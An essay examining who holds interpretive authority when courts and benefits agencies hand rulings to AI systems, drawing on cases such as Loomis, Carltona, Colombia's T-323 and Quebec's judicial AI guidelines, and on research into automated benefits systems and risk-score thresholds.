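# Who holds interpretive authority when institutions hand rulings to AI systems

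## What it means to hand a ruling to an AI system

Courts, government agencies and religious bodies issue rulings, which are decisions that apply a rule or text to a particular case and that their makers expect people to follow. For example, a judge sets bail, a benefits office refuses a late claim, or a Muslim scholar tells a questioner whether a loan is lawful. People follow rulings partly because they credit someone with interpretive authority, the recognised standing to settle what the rule or text means. Institutions now use AI systems to find precedents, summarise files, draft reasons, recommend outcomes and sometimes issue the decision itself. The signing official, meaning the judge, civil servant or cleric in whose name the ruling goes out, may then have done much less of the interpreting than the signature suggests. Lawyers, philosophers and religious scholars disagree about who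 holds interpretive authority in that situation.

### Interpreting, finding facts and predicting

For decades, people who claimed certain British social security benefits late could still receive the missed money if they showed "good cause" for the delay. In June 1974 a member of Parliament asked the government to define the phrase. According to Hansard (1974), the record of Parliament's proceedings, the minister replied that this was a question for the independent adjudicating authorities. He quoted the final one of these, the National Insurance Commissioner, who had held that good cause was a fact that "would probably have caused a reasonable person of his age and experience" to act as the claimant did. The minister's department paid the pensions, but he had no authority to interpret the phrase.

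The Department for Work and Pensions tells its decision makers that legislation never defined the phrase, so its meaning built up case by case. The department's manual summarizes the results. A claimant who didn't know the time limit fails unless the ignorance was reasonable. A claimant who carelessly mislaid a form also fails, but one whose solicitor filed late may succeed.

Finding the facts is separate from interpreting the rules. In 2004 a Social Security Commissioner, whose office had taken over the National Insurance Commissioner's work, ruled on the case of a man who had fallen ill in Bangladesh and let his housing benefit lapse. She had to work out when he was ill, which flights he had booked and what a landlord's office had told his daughters. She also held that once a tribunal has the right test in mind, whether good cause exists is a question of fact. On that approach, interpretation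 only supplies the test, and the rest of the decision depends on evidence.

The border between interpreting a rule and finding facts is harder to see in practice. The Upper Tribunal's *CU v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2024) concerned a man with chronic back pain who claimed Universal Credit, a means-tested British benefit, almost four months after he stopped work. In 1997, regulations had replaced good cause for some benefits with a closed list of circumstances, so good cause no longer applied to him. Disability was on the list, and the remaining question was whether his disability meant he could not reasonably have claimed sooner. The lower tribunal reasoned that a man who could telephone his doctor could have telephoned the benefits office. This looks like a finding of fact, but the Upper Tribunal called it an error of law because the lower tribunal had considered only his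 physical condition and not what he knew about the benefit system. The lower tribunal's misreading of the rule had determined which facts it considered. The case went back for a fresh hearing, the claimant lost again, and he appealed to the Upper Tribunal a second time.

Predicting what a person awaiting trial will do doesn't settle whether they should be released. American courts use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, which draws on nine factors to estimate how likely the person is to miss court, be arrested again or be arrested again for violence, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A jurisdiction may attach release recommendations to the scores, as Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* explains. Whoever writes those recommendations is judging how much risk the law on release tolerates.

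### Knowledge, office and the duty to answer

A professor of benefits law and a benefits tribunal are authorities in different senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), philosophers distinguish theoretical authorities, whose expert judgement gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give people a reason to act. Most theorists add that a practical authority's directive binds because of who issued it, whatever its content. The professor may understand good cause better than the tribunal does, but she cannot order anyone's arrears to be paid. Similarly, an AI system trained on every reported decision could become the best available expert on good cause without having authority over any claimant.

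Some traditions tie knowledge and authority together. The ijaza, a licence from a Muslim teacher allowing a student to transmit or teach a body of learning, both certifies the student's knowledge and gives them standing. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, linked the two differently, arguing that authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A ruler has what philosophers call de facto authority when people generally obey because they believe it has the right to command, whether or not it does. If officials and claimants came to treat a program's output as final, the program would have something like this authority, even though no law had granted it.

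Legitimacy has the same two senses. In the normative sense it is the right to rule, and in the sociological sense it is people's belief that the ruler has that right. Max Weber, who gave the sociological sense its classic form, traced the belief to tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in legality. A survey in which claimants approve of an automated benefits office would be evidence of legitimacy only in Weber's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports that the political theorist David Beetham thought Weber's account too simple. For Beetham, a power relationship is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. Claimants might put up with a machine's ruling even though they think that only someone who has heard them may judge them, and on Beetham's test that ruling would lack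 legitimacy.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability more tightly than everyday speech does, as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, perhaps a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, a sanction need not follow, but it must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. He also held that transparency alone is not enough, since publishing something does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. An agency that put its benefits software online for anyone to inspect would be transparent without being accountable to anyone.

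### Three kinds of system

In the oldest kind of system, a programmer turns the legal rule into a series of fixed conditions written as code. The program checks each file against them, so the same file always gets the same result.

A statistical risk score adds up points for facts that were associated with some outcome in past cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that the Public Safety Assessment weights each factor according to how strongly it relates to the outcome, then converts the totals for missed court dates and new arrests to scales from 1 to 6.

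A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, learns patterns from an enormous body of text and writes its reply by predicting which words are likely to come next. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases. Tumbridge and Peake's *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters?* quotes an April 2026 speech in which Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, said that such systems vary in how they answer the same question and that nobody can fully predict the answer in advance.

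Coded rules, predictive scores and LLMs would treat a phrase like "good cause" differently. Coded rules need a list of what counts. A predictive score would estimate how often officials accepted similar claims in the past, which predicts officials' decisions without interpreting the rule. An LLM would write a paragraph that applies some test, quite possibly the right one.

### Degrees of handing over

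To delegate a task is to let someone or something else do part or all of it while formally keeping the power to do it. Legislatures have long delegated to expert agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from how American law keeps such agencies in check: the legislature delegates for limited purposes and gives a guiding principle, the agency must give reasons, courts review its actions, and some matters may be best not delegated at all. The paper is about governing AI itself, but the same checks suit a benefits office that hands all or part of a ruling to an AI system.

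| Degree | What the system does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds rules and earlier decisions | Reads them, finds the facts, decides, writes |
| Summary | Condenses the file or the law | Decides from the short version, with the originals to hand |
| Draft | Writes a ruling with reasons | Edits and signs |
| Recommendation | Proposes an outcome, sometimes with a score | Accepts it or departs from it |
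| Automatic decision open to appeal | Issues the ruling | Sees the case only if the person appeals |
| Final decision | Issues a ruling that nobody can appeal | Nothing in the individual case |

The table's rows are ordered by how much the official gives up, not by how much can go wrong. The judicial guidance for England and Wales, as Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* describes it, accepts AI for summarising long texts but warns against it for legal research, the use nearest the top of the table.

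Suppose a country pays an allowance to people who care for a sick relative. They must claim within three months, but late applicants still get the money if they had "good cause", which the statute does not define. Marta Lind claims seven months after her mother's stroke because a volunteer at the public library, which stocks the agency's claim forms, wrongly told her to wait for a specialist's letter. The British manual suggests her case would be hard to decide. Unofficial advice does not normally establish good cause, but it may do so if the claimant reasonably took it for official or reliable, and advice from an organisation that makes claim forms available may also count. No tribunal in Lind's country has ruled on library volunteers, so somebody has to decide whether "good cause" covers her.

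If the agency uses AI only to search, the official handling Lind's claim reads the earlier decisions that the system returns and decides for himself what the phrase means in her case, within what the tribunals have already held. The system can still bias him by omitting decisions. If it returned twenty about illness and none about bad advice, he would read the phrase too narrowly. Lind can challenge all of this on appeal, including his failure to consider a decision that the search missed.

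With a summary, he reads one page instead of the sixty Lind sent. Although nobody has asked the system what "good cause" means, a page that mentions the stroke but leaves out the library already relies on a narrow reading of the rule, much like the one for which the Upper Tribunal overturned the decision in *CU*. He still decides what the term means, but from facts the system selected. Lind can point to her letter in the file and argue that he ignored it.

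When an LLM drafts a ruling, the interpretation appears in the text. The LLM writes that advice from an unofficial source cannot amount to good cause, and the official signs. If he checked that sentence against the case law, the interpretation is his, but if he only skimmed it, the interpretation came from the model. Lind can challenge the sentence because it appears in her letter, but she cannot tell whether he checked it. This matters to anyone reviewing the ruling because American agencies, Caputo notes, must give their true reasons and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. An official who signs an unread draft has arguably given no reasons of his own.

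The system can also recommend an outcome. A statistical model trained on ten years of late claims estimates Lind's chance of acceptance at 18 per cent, and the official's screen shows "refuse" for anything under 30. The officials who decided the old claims have shaped what "good cause" means here. So have the system's builders, the people who design, train, configure or buy it, because they set the threshold at 30. The official may overrule the recommendation, but he may also accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Lind can appeal against the refusal, though she may never learn that there was a threshold.

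An automatic decision involves no official unless the applicant appeals. If the system runs on code, its programmers have had to turn "good cause" into a list: serious illness, a death in the family, a fire, wrong advice from the agency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review*, which governs late appeals in American social security, lists nine situations, but only as examples, and the ninth is a catch-all for unusual or unavoidable circumstances. The Social Security Administration's *Good Cause for Late Filing* requires the judge to look at the circumstances of the case. Code has no obvious way to check for unusual circumstances, so the examples tend to become the whole rule. Library volunteers are not on the list, so the system sends a refusal overnight. An LLM could apply the catch-all, but it might give opposite answers to two applicants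 with Lind's story.

So the builders (or the model) have set the meaning of "good cause" for everyone who does not appeal. Lind can appeal on any ground, and a person will then decide again what "good cause" means. If she wins, she gets her money, but the next applicant whom a volunteer misled will get the same refusal unless someone also changes the system.

At the last degree there is no appeal, so whatever the system outputs about library volunteers is what "good cause" means for Lind. If an LLM produced that output, perhaps no person has ever considered the point. She can still write to her representative or challenge the law that set up the scheme, but nobody can demand an explanation of the ruling on her claim and reverse it. On that ruling, then, the agency answers to no forum in Bovens's sense.

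### Four views and the facts that divide them

There are four views on who holds interpretive authority in cases like Lind's. The first is that the official who signs the ruling holds it, whatever tools he used, because the law gave the power to his office. The second is that it belongs to the builders, who choose the list, the data and the threshold before any claim arrives. The third, stricter view is that nobody can hold it without being able to answer for the ruling, which would leave some automated rulings with no authority behind them. The fourth is that a model may hold it, provided it rules well.

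The disagreement is partly about values and partly about three questions of fact. Do the officials who sign the rulings still decide, or do they mostly approve what the system proposes? When a ruling is wrong, does the institution notice, reverse it and prevent similar errors, and does anyone have to answer for it? Do the people affected accept rulings made this way?

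## The view that the official who signs holds the authority

The official who refuses Marta Lind's claim can do so because a statute gives that power to whoever holds his post. On the first view, using an AI system does not change this. Whether he consults a textbook, a colleague or an LLM, the ruling is his, because the law recognises only his decision on her claim.

A practical argument also supports the view. Lind needs to know whose decision to challenge, and a signature gives her a named person. A tribunal can overturn the official's ruling, and his employer can discipline or dismiss him. If authority passed to whatever had influenced the ruling most, she would first have to find out how much of her file he had read and how far he had trusted the software, and the agency could blame the supplier. Keeping the authority in the office also gives the official a reason to check his drafts,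 since he will be blamed for their mistakes. Defenders of the view can admit that an official who never reads what he signs is doing his job badly, and still hold that the decision is his to make.

### Acting in the minister's name

English law has long let one person decide in another's name. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the government had requisitioned a company's food factory during the war, and the company objected that an official had made the decision without the minister considering it. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, so responsible officials act for them and the minister answers to Parliament for the result.

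Administrative lawyers use "delegation" more narrowly than most people do, for a transfer of the power itself, which normally needs permission from a statute. The *Carltona* principle avoids that requirement because, as Illingworth explains, the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that a minister should have personally considered the 1973 order interning Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, partly because detention without trial is so serious.

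Where a human official signs with a machine's help, *Carltona* applies as it stands, because the official is already the minister's alter ego. It is harder to apply to automatic decisions, such as the refusal sent to Lind overnight. A minister could answer to Parliament for choosing a bad program, just as he would for choosing an official too junior for the task. But Lord Greene had in mind people who could tell the minister why they had decided as they did, and a program that the department bought from a company fits that description poorly.

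An Australian case that Daly discusses in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* suggests that a machine cannot be a minister's alter ego. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, the tax office had sent a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a fixed sum in settlement of a taxpayer's debt, including interest. The majority ruled that there had been no "decision", because producing the letter had not involved "a mental process of reaching a conclusion", so the taxpayer could not hold the office to it. On that reasoning, a machine reaches no conclusion that the law could treat as the minister's. Daly points out that a statute authorising automated decisions would weaken the argument.

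English judges might still be more generous. Butler argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the rule against delegation, which was supposed to keep discretion with the proper decision-maker, now allows a great deal of delegation. He questions whether the rule still suits decisions made by algorithm.

### The risk score in *Loomis*

The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which concerned a judge who signed a sentence after seeing a risk score. Prosecutors alleged that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the other charges were dropped, but the judge could take them into account.

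The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime and adding that Loomis's history and the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed consecutive terms totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

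Loomis argued that this violated due process. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors, so he could not check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. He also argued that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. An expert witness for the defence testified that the judge did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

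The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could correct the 21 questions and answers listed there, including one that recorded twelve previous arrests, and could also argue that the score was wrong. This answers only part of his complaint, because someone who can check the inputs but not the weights cannot tell whether the score is right. The court accepted that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals, but thought the score could still help a judge who weighed it with other evidence. It also held that using sex made the tool more accurate and that, in any case, Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

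The court did restrict what judges may do with the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings that:

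- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors;
- the scores rest on group data;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- its makers intended it for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

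The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the sentencing judge had explained at a later hearing that it "would have been exactly the same" without the COMPAS score, which had only reinforced what the other factors showed. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had never mentioned COMPAS. The court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, and so had decided the sentence himself.

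That is a demanding test in principle, but the evidence that the judge met it was thin. It came from his own account while defending the sentence, and at sentencing he had named the risk tools among his reasons. People can't always tell what they would have thought without a piece of information. The case also offers less guidance than it seems to for a judge whose mind the score did change, because the court approved the sentence believing that the score had made no difference to it.

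Two justices who agreed with the result saw some of this. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction is clear enough on paper but hard to apply to the sentencing transcript. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, and she thought her own court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, and when the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked, they got few answers.

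### What judges may hand to an LLM

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's constitutional court applied a similar test to a judge's use of ChatGPT. The mother of an autistic boy had taken legal action against his health insurer over fees and the cost of transport to his therapy. The judge who heard the appeal in January 2023 upheld a ruling in the boy's favour and copied ChatGPT's answers to several questions into the judgment. The constitutional court asked whether the judge or the AI had decided the case. It found that the judge had, because the judgment set out his position, the constitutional provisions, the relevant precedent and his conclusion before it turned to ChatGPT, and it therefore found no breach of due process.

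The court relied on the order of the text, which is weak evidence of the order in which the judge thought. A judge who asked the chatbot first could write the same judgment. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's judiciary, notes in its official guide to the ruling that this judge's questions were about how the case might be resolved, and that he disclosed his use of the tool only partially and included information that was not entirely accurate.

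In future cases, a decision that an AI makes without a judge's own assessment is invalid, whoever signs it. Judges may not delegate to AI the interpretation of facts, the weighing of evidence, the reasoning or the decision. They may use it to search case law or to correct and summarise texts under supervision, but they should put only descriptive questions to a chatbot not built and authorised for Colombian law, and never ask it how to resolve a case. Judges who use AI in a ruling must tell the parties how they used it and verify its output.

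Quebec's courts also draw the line by task. Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that by 2024 several judges were using AI tools personally, without oversight. The issue became more urgent in March 2026, when a newspaper reported that a Quebec decision had referred to cases that did not exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). On 31 August the province's four chief judges signed common guidelines, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines bar judges from delegating any part of a decision to generative AI (systems such as LLMs that produce new content) and from blaming an error on the tool.

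The guidelines allow translation and language corrections (though not of draft judgments), chronologies of facts the judge has already identified, searches within a specific document and "strictly descriptive" summaries. A descriptive summary may report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. That limit is hard to keep to. The one-page summary of Lind's file leaves out the library volunteer, which already amounts to a judgement that she is irrelevant. Quebec's answer is to have the judge check everything against the source, though the chief judges concede that this may sometimes cancel out the time saved.

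The guidelines in Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) are recommendations, although the chief judges spoke of rigorously regulating AI use by all judges when they announced them. With the attached optional checklist, judges can check whether they worked out an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Such a record would be much better evidence than either the Wisconsin or the Colombian court had.

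The European Union's AI Act (2024) mainly regulates the tools themselves. It classes as high-risk AI systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It excludes purely administrative aids, such as software that anonymises judgments. Suppliers of high-risk systems must document them, manage their risks and design them so that the person in charge can watch for automation bias and override the output. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain with a human. The suppliers' duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

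The June version of a California bill would have required judges to disclose whether they or anyone helping them had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Legislators replaced this requirement with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material and consider whether to disclose its use in what they give the public.

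California's SB 574 became law on 30 September 2026. The final text, given in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), bars arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties choose instead of a court, from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill, already offers an AI system that decides construction disputes when the parties opt for it. The enacted text does not bar judges from delegating decisions to AI, although the R Street Institute, a think tank, described the bill as doing so. Most California bills signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy.

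### A ruling with no thought behind it

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling, "without any discretionary human thought". Eugene Volokh, a law professor, quotes the federal court's order at length in Reason. American judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, with two exceptions, and the litigant argued that both applied. The litigant claimed that issuing a ruling no human had thought about was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegated all of her decision-making had acted in the clear absence of all jurisdiction.

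Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case in August 2026 without finding out whether the state judge had used AI. To decide whether an act is judicial, a court asks whether it is a normal judicial function, happened in the judge's chambers, concerned a case before her and arose from dealing with her in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is plainly a judicial act. The litigant had cited no authority on jurisdiction.

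This approach considers the kind of act, regardless of how much thought went into it. That is nearly the purest form of the first view, though it comes from a single trial-level federal court deciding only whether a judge could be sued. Immunity also protects judges who rule corruptly or absurdly, so an act can be judicial without being lawful. The ruling could still be overturned on appeal. A Colombian court would treat it as invalid if the allegation were true, and the Australian judges in *Pintarich* might have said that nobody had made a decision.

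Volokh notes that the litigant can raise the objection on appeal in the state courts, ask a higher court to order the judge to act properly, or complain to the body that disciplines judges. In Bovens's terms, the judge still has forums to answer to, and the holding removes only the civil suit. How well the remaining forums work is less certain. The R Street Institute observes that judges face few formal consequences for AI errors, even after federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw faulty rulings. A litigant who doesn't know that a judge used AI can appeal the mistakes in the ruling but not the way the judge produced it. California's abandoned disclosure rule would have helped such litigants.

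### Signatures and clerks

The main objection to this view is that a signature can be a formality. If an official signs forty refusals in an afternoon without opening a file, his signatures don't show that he judged any of the cases. Public law gives some support to this objection. Zerilli quotes the legal scholar Marion Oswald's warning that a public body whose staff "come to rely unthinkingly" on an algorithm could be illegally restricting its own discretion, or illegally delegating the decision to whoever runs the algorithm.

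Defenders of the view can accept all of that. When a court overturns such a refusal because the official failed to use his power to decide, it assumes that the power was his. But this reply works only if someone notices the failure. Otherwise, the system determines what the ruling says, though the official still formally holds the authority.

One argument for this view is that the law has accepted drafts by subordinates for generations. American judges routinely sign opinions drafted by their law clerks, who are usually recent graduates. In the *Morgan* cases, about prices at the Kansas City stockyards, the US Supreme Court held in 1936 that the official who decides must consider the evidence, though subordinates may sift and analyse it for him. In 1941, in the same dispute, the court said that the litigants should not have been allowed to question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he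 had studied the record, and it compared him with a judge. Courts have therefore long presumed that whoever signs a decision has made it, and they generally refuse to examine how the signer reached it. It is hard to see why a draft from an LLM should be worse than the same draft from a law clerk.

A judge can ask a clerk why a case is missing from a draft, and the clerk can remember. An LLM will also give an explanation if asked, but it generates that explanation afresh, and the result may not describe how the draft came about. Judges also hire their clerks and can dismiss them, but they did not train the models in the AI tools they use. According to the Assembly committee, the Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an "AI clerk" from the company Learned Hand that combines LLMs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and courts in at least nine other states are running pilots of their own.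 A human clerk's misreading of a statute usually affects only one judge's drafts, whereas a fault in a shared tool can appear in the drafts of every judge who uses it.

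## The view that authority passes to those who build the system

A shared system applies one reading of a rule to every case. On the second view, the people who build it therefore hold the interpretive authority that the statute assigns to officials. At Marta Lind's benefits agency, programmers had reduced "good cause" to a list before she applied.

The case for the view is that programmers make their choices before claims arrive, and those choices apply to every claimant. An official who thinks that bad advice from a library volunteer should count can help one claimant, but a programmer who adds it to the list helps everyone who was given such advice. If the programmer never thinks of library volunteers, the system turns all those people away. In that respect, writing the list is more like making a regulation than deciding a claim. But regulations usually go through a public procedure, whereas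 Lind can't find out who wrote the list or put an argument to them.

### From the front desk to the software team

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the classic statement of this view. It uses the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, an official who deals directly with the public and has so much discretion that his habits amount to policy. It traces how two Dutch agencies changed as they adopted computers.

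Officials at one student grant agency once had to estimate the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department concluded that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store records and print letters. Each step that it automated forced it to standardise the step before, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided each case alone, and a person looked at it only if the student objected.

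The other agency collected traffic fines. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, so a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then cameras and a central computer took over, with a fixed fine for each offence, and a missing sign no longer made a difference.

Bovens and Zouridis concluded that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts had become the new street-level bureaucrats, because they choose the definitions and decide what vague terms mean. The student grant system supports this better than the traffic fines do. Its designers interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. For traffic fines, the legislature had removed the discretion, which left the programmers little to interpret.

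The two researchers limited their claim to large agencies that handle thousands of cases under detailed if-then rules. They did not think the change was all bad, since a computer can't look out of the window to see whether an applicant has come by car. But they worried that Parliament had never debated the change and could not check how designers turned its laws into code.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions and settled about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. In both systems the content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable". The software was old, staff had patched it for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. If nobody can find a rule, it is hard to name the builder who holds authority over it, which is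 a difficulty for the view that authority passes to those who build the system.

Zouridis and colleagues also note that the formal structure of authority does not change. Software engineers, like front-line officials, work under the powers of ministers and senior managers, and someone at the top must approve each new application. Defenders of the first view could cite this as support. But a manager who approves a software update may know as little about the interpretation of "travel expenses" built into it as an official who signs forty refusals knows about the files behind them.

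### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Citron (2008), an American law professor, wrote in *Technological Due Process* that "code writers also interpret policy". Computer languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, programmers prefer yes-or-no questions, and few of them know benefits law. Her example is an American rule that limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions. A programmer in a hurry may code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

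Colorado launched a new benefits system in September 2004. Over the next two and a half years, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Others denied Medicaid to pregnant women and stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some rules granted benefits wrongly, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, compared with a national rate of 5.5 per cent.

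A private company built the engine that ran the rules, but the state's own programmers wrote the tables that contained them, so the wrong readings came from inside the government. They were also hard to remove. A Denver newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the state didn't correct the rule until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors.

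A builder can in effect change the law without coding a rule. In 2005, Florida's online benefits application required people to choose their status from a menu that had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled such relatives to apply, but the form was the only way to do so, and caseworkers could not override it. The state agreed to fix the form after a lawsuit.

These cases show that builders can determine what a rule means in practice for years, even when their version contradicts the law. It is less clear that this gives them authority. Interpretive authority has to be recognised, and nobody recognised Colorado's programmers as having it. Claimants who accepted a refusal did so because they thought it was the state's decision. The programmers' reading was also rejected as soon as anyone with power compared it with the statute. *The Automated Administrative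 State* (2020) attributes wrong rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes or inattention, and it is odd to credit people with interpretive authority over a question they did not notice they were answering.

The best reply is that authority matters because it settles questions, and the code had settled the matter for a cancer patient who lost her cover in 2005. I would claim only that the builders controlled the outcome by using the agency's authority, and that most claimants had no way to distinguish the builders' control from that authority.

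### What a risk score has already decided

Coded rules contain an interpretation of the law that someone could read. A risk score looks like a plain prediction, but its makers also have to interpret the law to produce it.

First, the makers choose what to predict. A bail law may refer to danger to the public, but no database records danger. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, lists the usual substitutes: rearrest, a missed court date or a new conviction. Each gives "reoffending" a different meaning. If the makers choose rearrest, someone arrested by mistake counts as a reoffender, while a burglar who is never caught does not. If they choose conviction, mistaken arrests usually drop out, but so does every case that prosecutors abandon. The makers must also decide how long to track people, since more will reoffend within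 three years than within six months.

Next, they choose which facts to count and how much weight to give them. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment appear to have rounded their statistical weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The rounding is sensible, but it can move someone from one score to the next.

Finally, someone decides where "high risk" begins. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 defendants. It gives 400 of them a 10 per cent chance of rearrest, 300 a 20 per cent chance, 150 a 30 per cent chance, 100 a 40 per cent chance and 50 a 60 per cent chance. The court releases everyone, and the rearrest rate in each group exactly matches the estimate, so the police rearrest 215 people. These numbers are invented, and no real tool is this reliable.

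| "High risk" starts at | People labelled high risk | Labelled and rearrested | Labelled but not rearrested | Rearrested without the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 50 | 30 | 20 | 185 |
| 40 per cent | 150 | 70 | 80 | 145 |
| 30 per cent | 300 | 115 | 185 | 100 |
| 20 per cent | 600 | 175 | 425 | 40 |

A defendant with a 30 per cent chance of rearrest is high risk in the bottom two rows but not in the top two, although nothing about him or the prediction has changed. Lowering the cut-off from 40 to 30 per cent labels as high risk 45 more people whom the police will rearrest and 105 more whom they won't. Whether the lower cut-off is better depends on how much worse it is to release someone who offends than to detain someone who would not have. Better statistics can't settle that, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off "a normative rather than an empirical matter".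 A bail law leaves that weighing to the judge, but when the judge sees only the words "high risk", whoever set the cut-off has already done it.

Researchers often avoid choosing a cut-off by measuring how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who reoffended than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. One review put six American pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, between 0.64 and 0.73. A court can use this measure to choose between tools, but not to decide which scores count as high risk.

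Judges still make the ruling after they see a risk label, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that they often override risk-scoring tools and that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. For risk scores in American criminal courts, then, the second view is more accurate about what the builders have put into the label than about who decides the case.

### When the score counts as the decision

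European law has gone further and sometimes treats the score itself as the decision. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a person who was refused a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

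The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the lender could not explain how the score was calculated, and the agency would have had no duty to do so if it had not made a decision.

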